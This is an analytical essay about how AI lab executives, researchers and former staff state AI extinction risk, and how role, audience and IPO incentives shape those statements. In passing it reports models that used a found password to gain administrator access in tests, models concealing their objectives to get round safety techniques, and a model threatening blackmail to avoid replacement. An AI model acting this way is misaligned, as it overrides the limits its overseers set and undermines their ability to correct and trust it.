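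Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mint's *Anthropic sets IPO price band at $70-$78* calls the November pair the company's first frontier release since Amodei's appeal, which leaves out Opus 5.5. Mint also reports that Anthropic built additional evaluations and monitoring tools before releasing the November models. These releases don't contradict the essay, because Amodei asked the industry to slow down together, but outsiders can't point to a release that Anthropic delayed because of the essay.

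### What Anthropic told its investors

Journalists expected Anthropic's IPO prospectus to be awkward. On 10 September Semafor's business column called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to write its own version of the risk section. Later that month Reuters saw an early version of the prospectus with about 80 pages on risk, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, with 93 pages of risk factors. They made up 28% of the document, compared with at most 15% of SpaceX's S-1.

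*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of the risk sections in company filings. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600. The second-longest, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to humanity's survival, so legal habit probably accounts for much of the length. Meta's filing also dates from 2012, when risk sections were generally shorter.

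The wording is better evidence than the length. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems developed or operated without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company said people had raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it, among researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry.

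The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this plays the danger down. He objects to the brevity, the passive voice, and the way Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The passage IBTimes UK quotes partly supports him. In it, Anthropic admits that its own people share the concern, but includes them in a long list of worried parties, as if the company were one observer among many. An investor who read only that passage would not learn that the company's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

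Hubinger's estimate is his unconditional probability, while Anthropic's warning applies to AI that someone misuses or allows too much autonomy, which sounds like other people's carelessness. But the self-improvement that thezvi sees at the core of Anthropic's business plan requires a good deal of autonomy. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a similar point to CBS News, saying that the company wants money for increasingly autonomous systems while conceding that its safety work may fall behind them.

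Mills takes the opposite view of the filing and calls it "unusually candid". Her best evidence is what Anthropic disclosed about its existing models. Four of them had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure how aligned they are might decline as a result, which won't please customers who need reliable software.

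Mills and thezvi can both be right because they judge different parts of the document. Anthropic was specific about misbehaviour that had already happened and brief about extinction. It had good reason for this, since securities law penalises a company far more readily for omitting an incident than for not speculating about extinction.

It is harder to tell how frank the company was about blackmail, because press accounts differ. Mills reports a warning that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already exhibited behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK describes the passage as a concern about advanced future systems, not a claim about how Claude behaves now. Anthropic's published research is closer to Mills's version. In May 2025 the company reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. An investor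 would learn about that from the passage only if it said that models have already behaved this way, rather than that they could.

Anthropic's lawyers also presented unusual subjects as ordinary commercial matters. IBTimes UK reports that the company discussed whether its models might be sentient and noted an internal debate about their moral status. The consequence it listed for shareholders was that regulators or campaigners might restrict the business. Boston 25 News finds a similar approach in the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, which presents the offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

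Anthropic amended the filing twice before the sale. The Tech Portal reports that an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) calls the 10 November filing Amendment No. 2. Both outlets discuss the amendments in terms of revenue, price and share counts. The shares sold at $83, above the $70 to $78 range, and began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 and closed just over $97, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows.

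### Role, audience and question

| Date | Speaker and role | Main audience | Statement | Main stakes for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei, chief executive | Press and policymakers | 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" | Company's reputation and fundraising |
| 7 or 8 September 2026 | Coxon, pretraining researcher | Public and colleagues | Both labs are gambling with people's lives | Gave up his job; gained attention |
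| By 9 September | Hubinger, alignment science lead | Public and colleagues | Above 10% for human extinction within a decade; no plan yet | Team's resources, his shares, his department's record |
| By 9 September | Marks, Cognitive Oversight lead | Public and colleagues | AI could cause extinction; senior staff worry most | Team's resources, his shares |
| 12 September | Amodei | Governments, competitors, public | A shared delay of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Influence on rules; growth, if everyone slows |
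| 26 October | Anthropic, through its officers and lawyers | Investors and the SEC | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" | Sale price of the shares; lawsuits |
| Mid-November | Amodei | Investors | An "age of miracles" | Sale price of the shares |
| 19 November | Amodei | New shareholders, staff, public | Anthropic will pace its work for as long as safety requires | Trading price; being held to the promise |

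The two percentages in the table are answers to different questions, so they can't show a difference between executives and safety staff. Of the September statements that Nolan and Stanciuc report, only Hubinger's includes a figure. Comparing the roles therefore means comparing the wording of the statements.

Coxon, who trained models, and two safety researchers said much the same thing in the same week about whether AI might kill everyone, although their jobs should have given them opposite incentives. Their jobs may have had little effect on what they said, or Coxon may have been unusual for the pretraining team, as his resignation suggests. Pretraining staff who thought he was exaggerating had little reason to post about it, and those still at the company stood to gain from its expected stock listing.

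The speakers differed more about Anthropic's conduct. Coxon thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, while Hubinger thought it was doing its best, though both knew about the race with competitors and the lack of a plan. One would expect motivated reasoning on both sides here, because people who stay at a company or leave it need to believe that their choice was justified. Agreeing on the probability of extinction would not settle the disagreement, since one person who thinks the risk is 10% may work at Anthropic to reduce it and another may refuse to work there because of it.

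Audience has a clearer effect, and Amodei's statements show it best because the speaker stays the same. In September he wrote for governments and competitors about the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Two days before the shares began trading, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) described him as pitching an "age of miracles". He was putting a different half of his view first, but as far as anyone can tell he had not changed his mind. He had been writing about both the dangers and the benefits for years, including a long essay in 2024 on how AI might cure diseases and end poverty.

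By the model above, Anthropic's warning in the prospectus should have been the most accurate of the set, because a misstatement carries the heaviest penalties in a registration statement. Instead the company gave no figure, which lowers the legal risk but doesn't help the public learn what its executives believe.

Amodei sounded firmest on the day the shares began to trade. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe and will stay under human control. He said that neither business nor political pressure would change this. thezvi reads the prospectus as more guarded, with Anthropic willing to take in embedded outside evaluators on its own but insisting that any slowdown in development apply to the whole industry. The two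 positions conflict if a model is due and Amodei is not yet confident that it is safe. He made the stronger promise a day after Anthropic had fixed the price of its offering. The timing may only reflect the occasion, but investors who bought at $83 had not seen the promise when they bought.

### Are executives calmer in public than in private?

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and voice more fear in private. If senior staff are the most worried people in the company, Marks's remark about seniority fits this claim, because the prospectus that the company's officers and directors signed is the mildest statement in the table. But Marks did not say that senior staff hide their concern. He works with some of them, and his impression may come from things they also say openly.

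The claim is strongest when limited to phrasing. Amodei wrote of something going "seriously wrong" in the same week that Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans. Amodei may privately share Hubinger's estimate and want to sound measured, or he may have a wider range of disasters in mind, as his explanations of his 25% figure suggest. His wording fits both equally well. Nolan reports that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, so his choice of words matters to the business whatever he believes.

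Coxon's claim is less convincing when applied to numbers, at least for Amodei. A chief executive trying to sound sensible would be unlikely to volunteer a one-in-four chance of disaster, and Amodei's figure is higher than most AI researchers give for extinction or something as bad. His private estimate could be higher still, but nobody has produced a document or a named witness to support this. Coxon was describing people at two companies, and he could be right about many of them and wrong about Amodei. Altman, who declined to choose between ten, eight and six per cent, is a better example of what Coxon meant.

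### Were the warnings marketing before a listing?

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to list its shares, so anything its staff said in September could affect the sale. That month The State of AI, a little-known news site, made the most careful version of the charge that the company's risk warnings were marketing. It argued that for five years Anthropic had had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, and that doing so had set it apart from competitors as the safety-conscious company. It predicted that Anthropic would have more to lose once officers and directors had to sign a statement of the risks and four of the largest banks had to underwrite the offering.

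Anthropic kept its warning about humanity when such talk became expensive, though it shortened it. A company would be expected to drop empty talk at that point. The shorter warning is weaker than what the company's staff were saying in public, which gives the charge some support, but lawyers would have cut a sincere warning in much the same way. Anthropic was already selling its caution to business customers, and Boston 25 News calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential the company's main selling point in some ways. So the warnings had commercial value long before anyone planned a listing.

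The September posts are hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic did not choose the date of Coxon's resignation, and Hubinger and Marks were answering him. A marketing department might like a safety lead to call the technology immensely powerful, but it would not want him to add that the company has no plan for controlling it. Amodei's essay is easier to explain as marketing, because the company could control its timing and because it made Anthropic look responsible while asking competitors to slow down too. But he had given a similar estimate of the danger since 2023, when a stock market listing was years away, and lawyers usually want executives to say less in the months before a listing.

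It is impossible to tell from the share price whether the warnings raised or lowered Anthropic's valuation, because too much else was affecting it. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its May funding round and about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting employees' options, but revenue for the first nine months of the year had also grown from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion. Investors had discussed $2 trillion in early October, and Mint reports that by November one of them called $1.5 trillion a stretch. Higher interest rates, election results and opposition to data centres were all pushing down AI stocks at the time.

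Alongside the public offering, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to The Tech Portal. These companies make or sell computing power, which Anthropic would need less of in a slowdown. They had read the essay two months earlier, as well as the prospectus, and evidently did not expect the talk of slowing down to lead Anthropic to order fewer chips.

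## People who changed role or left

Surveys compare different people, who may have disagreed about AI long before they took their jobs. Someone who changes jobs keeps the same temperament, education and habits of speech, so a change in their risk estimate is easier to connect with the change in their interests.

A new job can change what someone says about AI risk (strategic reporting) or what they believe about it (motivated reasoning). It distorts their risk estimate only to the extent that the estimate changes with the job and new evidence doesn't explain the change.

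Evidence about AI keeps changing, so the best available way to judge a shift in someone's risk estimate after they leave a lab is to compare it with the shift of a colleague who saw the same evidence and stayed. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 10% while she worked at a lab and 25% a year after leaving, and a colleague who stayed went from 10% to 18% over the same period. New evidence would account for about 8 of her 15 points, and the other 7 would coincide with her departure. She may be exaggerating now, or she may have been holding back before, and the comparison doesn't show which.

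Nobody seems to have collected statements that AI researchers made before and after changing role or leaving. Dated statements from both periods exist for several well-known people, but few of them answered the same question twice.

| Person | Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI researcher to Anthropic chief executive, 2021 | July 2017: extinction is a "tail risk" | 2023: 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe; 2025: 25% |
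| Sam Altman | Start-up investor to OpenAI co-founder, December 2015 | February 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | September 2024: essay that omits extinction; 2026: no figure, but the risk is unacceptable |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, May 2023 | March 2023: extinction is "not inconceivable" | December 2024: 10% to 20% within thirty years |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI, January 2021 | August 2019: misalignment costs about 10% of the future's value | April 2023: 22% for an AI takeover |
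| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, April 2024 | No published percentage from his time there | June 2024: 70%; October 2026: about 80% |
| Yann LeCun | Left Meta, late 2025 | June 2023: the fear is "preposterously ridiculous" | October 2026: not worried |

### Amodei and Altman before their companies

In October 2013 Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in AI. He spent part of a day arguing about strategy with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published an edited transcript (MIRI, 2014). Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened by saying that he, Amodei and the Stanford graduate student Jacob Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy.

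Amodei took the danger seriously but doubted some of the arguments made in the discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile and then, once it is powerful enough, fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei replied that a system able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy, so it would be strange for its goal to be so crude. He also suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would first make some disabling mistake. MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, which gives no probabilities, lists him and Karnofsky as thinking it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, which Yudkowsky thought hard.

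By July 2017 Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Its safety team had two people, including him, and he was trying to hire more. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that an AI could in principle destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this likely. He thought the most likely outcome might be that things turn out fine. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, and said he was not trying to slow AI progress and might be speeding it up a little.

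As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei has sounded more worried. Seven people from OpenAI started the company at the beginning of 2021 (Perry, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*). Amodei's 25% doesn't contradict what he said in 2017, because a good outcome can still be the most probable one, and his later figures include deliberate misuse, which he had described in 2017 as a separate worry. His view of speed did change, since as a researcher he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and as an executive he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

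There is good reason to think that evidence caused much of this change. Amodei spoke to the blogger jefftk in the same month as the Wiblin interview, and *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarises his views. Amodei thought that if AI that matches people across most tasks took a long time and needed many breakthroughs, research on giving it the right goals would have time to catch up. If it came soon, through extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling, the risk would be much higher. Labs have since made much of their progress by scaling. Years before he had a company, Amodei had said what would make him more worried, and he became more worried when it happened.

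However, he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the models that persuaded the industry to scale up, and a belief that scaling will soon produce very powerful AI suits Anthropic's investors. His record doesn't fit the theory about safety budgets well, since he sounded calmer when he needed staff for a two-person team than when he controlled the whole budget.

His interest in coordination also predates Anthropic. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In slides from that year, Hedley proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race and eventually work with an international body. The proposal came too early to have been part of a plan to sell shares in 2026.

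But Amodei then started a company that added another competitor to the race. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he had described its general idea that people who want to work on AI safety have to be at the forefront of AI. That belief justified his job there and later justified Anthropic. If a job has distorted Amodei's thinking, it may have affected this belief more than his estimate of the danger.

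Altman's views changed in a different way. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but less likely to kill everyone. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that reprints this piece and its sequel, notes that both predate OpenAI. In the sequel, he asked governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that would slow bad actors and speed up good ones.

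That June he told a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) also reports him saying that, if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. On 25 May, before the June remark, he had emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI", the idea that became OpenAI. The February post is therefore better evidence of his views before he had any stake in a lab, though people often quote the June remark for this.

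Altman's public warnings were milder by 2024 and 2025, although by his own 2015 reasoning he should have grown more worried as AI systems became far more capable. He could reply that he was reassured because OpenAI had released a series of models without disaster. Still, judged by his 2015 post, his statements in those two years look understated.

### Hinton, Christiano and Kokotajlo

Hinton had worked at Google for ten years when CBS asked him, in March 2023, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He said it was not inconceivable and declined to say more. He resigned within weeks, explaining that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, though he added that the company had acted very responsibly. He has since estimated the probability as a percentage many times.

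Hinton's job probably didn't change what he believed. He has said that he became alarmed early in 2023, before he resigned, when he concluded that digital systems might learn better than brains do. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, became publicly alarmed in the same months without leaving a job. Hinton's departure explains why he began to speak freely, but it isn't needed to explain his fear, because both men were reacting to the same new systems.

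Hinton has also said that his own view of the risk is above 50%, but that he states a lower range because other experts he respects are less worried. No one has shown as large a gap between independent view and stated figure for a serving executive. Hinton's gap comes only from giving weight to his colleagues' opinions, which is sensible and has nothing to do with money.

LeCun, by contrast, dismissed the danger of AI when he was Meta's chief AI scientist and still does now that he runs his own $3 billion AI company. His move is a poor test of whether incentives shaped his statements, because both jobs gave him reasons to dislike alarm about AI.

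Of the people in the table who left, only Christiano has a percentage from before he left. In August 2019, while he worked on alignment at OpenAI, he told AI Impacts that failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and said he had more or less made the number up. He left in January 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, in the same post as his 46% estimate.

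His 2019 figure is the expected loss of the future's value, while the 22% in his 2023 post is the chance of a takeover, so the two figures alone don't show that his estimate doubled. If a takeover destroyed half of the future's value on average, a 22% chance of one would mean an expected loss of 11%, almost exactly his 2019 figure. If a takeover destroyed all of it, his estimate did double, and the release of GPT-4 a month before the post might explain the change. In either case, the large difference between 10% and 46% is mostly because they answer different questions.

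In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a board member. Axios reports that he repeated his fear of AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement and wrote that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of superintelligence. Rejoining the company evidently didn't stop him from warning about these risks. He gave no percentage, but in 2023 he published separate probabilities for several outcomes. If he answered the same questions as a director, the comparison would be cleaner than any in the table.

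Kokotajlo worked for two nonprofits, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, before he joined OpenAI in 2022. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, forecast rapid AI progress. Holding OpenAI shares for two years did not make him optimistic. He has said he resigned because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, which is a judgment about OpenAI more than about the size of the risk.

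He put about $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone who accepts that risk to stay free to speak probably believes what he goes on to say. But he could be sincere and still wrong, so the risk he took doesn't show whether 70% was a good estimate.

Leaving also gave Kokotajlo a new set of interests. He now runs a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, and his influence depends on people taking its warnings seriously. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi lists him among the witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026. In 2024 he put the chance of AI causing destruction or catastrophic harm at 70%. While he was doing this work, his estimate rose to about 80%, for the narrower outcome of AI killing everyone. The incidents of summer 2026 could easily justify an increase of that size, but two years of making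 the case in public could also have produced it. Without a percentage from his time at OpenAI, we can't say whether leaving changed his estimate.

### Quiet leavers and people who joined

News coverage of departures overrepresents worried people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left in February 2024 and wrote that nothing had happened and there was no drama. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, and said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. Both left in the same year as Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, whose complaints are much better known.

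Suppose that 100 people leave a lab in a year, that ten of them think the company is reckless, and that five of those ten say so in public. If the other 90 say nothing about risk, the public hears about it only from people who were alarmed, even though 90 of the 100 were not. Suppose also that the five left because they were worried. Their risk estimates were already high before they left, so those estimates aren't evidence of how leaving affects a person's judgment.

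Robert O'Callahan recently resigned from Google, where his DeepMind team was working on chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper. He wrote that he enjoyed the work and loved the people, but had to quit because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

thezvi says that interviews about extinction tend to come from former employees because the labs discourage current ones, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies using doom as marketing would not silence the staff who could supply it. This is a good argument against the crude version of the marketing theory. It is weaker against a company that wants only its chief executive to deliver the warnings, in words it has chosen. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time, and lawyers restrict what employees may say before a listing whatever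 the subject is.

People who move in the other direction, from nonprofits into labs, should lower their risk estimates if owning shares makes people complacent. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. In 2021, while he was at MIRI, five of its staff put the chance of a drastic loss of the future's value at 80% on average. His public figure at Anthropic, above 10% for extinction within a decade, can't be compared directly with that average because it is a minimum, covers a narrower outcome and has a deadline. The five may not have included him either. His estimate may therefore have fallen a lot or not changed at all.

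Karnofsky also changed roles, moving from philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. Steinhardt, who agreed with Amodei on most points in 2013, became a professor at Berkeley. Asking Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt the same question today would be a small but unusually good test, because in 2013 they all doubted MIRI's arguments and none worked at an AI company.

### Alexander's argument about outsiders and founders

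In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses several of these histories to argue against the idea that companies invent the danger. He considers three supposed motives: making the product sound powerful, distracting people from present harms, and obtaining rules that shut out smaller competitors. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly dumb. Alexander isn't neutral, because he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but readers can check most of his evidence.

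His evidence from outsiders comes mainly from AI Impacts' 2024 survey. He describes its respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, and says 72% of them wanted to prioritise AI safety research more. He also cites Hinton, Bengio and people who left the labs, including Jacob Coxon. If executives were inventing the risk, disinterested experts should have given estimates near zero, and they didn't. The survey doesn't rule out a smaller exaggeration, since an executive who privately puts the risk at 10% but publicly says 25% could also point to plenty of worried experts.

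The people who left support this argument less than they seem to. Alexander's list includes only people who quit and warned about AI risk, so it leaves out anyone who quit unworried. He also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google.

His evidence about founders is stronger, because nobody could profit in 2013 from a company founded in 2021. But "the exact same warnings" overstates the continuity. In 2013 Amodei argued that MIRI exaggerated, and in 2017 he wanted to take precautions without slowing anything down. The early record shows that the concern came before the company, but it doesn't rule out that the company affected how large the concern became or which remedies Amodei preferred. A founder may also begin with a sincere belief and keep it partly because it is good for business.

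Alexander says that inside OpenAI Amodei was anxious to the point of paranoia and kept insisting that the work was too dangerous to release. In February 2019, when Amodei was one of its research leaders, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In hindsight the caution was excessive, although OpenAI also presented the delay as an experiment in responsible publication. So Amodei may have tended to overstate near-term dangers before he had a company to promote, in which case commercial incentives can't explain the tendency.

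A risk estimate and a request for a slowdown can also have different motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of AI doom, mentions a theory that is not among Alexander's three, that industry leaders want to pace AI development because they have spent huge sums on a race that none of them can win. The warnings of 2015 and 2017 are not evidence against this theory, because the spending came later. An executive could have sincerely feared AI for a decade and still have had a financial motive for requesting a slowdown in 2026.

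Even if Alexander is right, his argument is mainly about whether executives exaggerate the risk, and it does little to address whether they understate it. Suppose outside experts put the risk at 10%, and executives who have seen unreleased models privately put it at 20% but say 10% in public. The two groups would sound equally concerned, as Alexander says they do, but the executives would be hiding half of their estimate. The comparison with outsiders can't rule out this possibility, and Altman's record and Hinton's silence at Google are relevant evidence for assessing it.

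The argument also doesn't show whether people in safety work overrate the danger. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and then founded an alignment nonprofit, while Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and now warns about AI for a living. Someone who suspects that safety staff overrate the danger would expect both to do so, inside a lab or outside it. Researchers who moved from safety teams to jobs unrelated to AI would be a better comparison, but few of them have published estimates.

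Departures may become harder to interpret because some campaigners now ask people to resign. Scott Alexander opposes this strategy, which he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that people who quit major labs while raising alarms are obviously having an effect. He also summarises Alexander's concern that, without a global pause, making AI safe depends on having companies that take alignment seriously, so the strategy would hurt the chances of success. Someone who resigns as part of a campaign has a reason to make the announcement as alarming as possible, even if their concern is sincere.

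Resignations also change the average risk estimate among the staff who remain. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, if ten of the worried half resigned, the average would fall from 12.5% to about 11.7%. Critics who saw the lower figure in a survey the following year would probably attribute it to the staff's shares rather than to the resignations.
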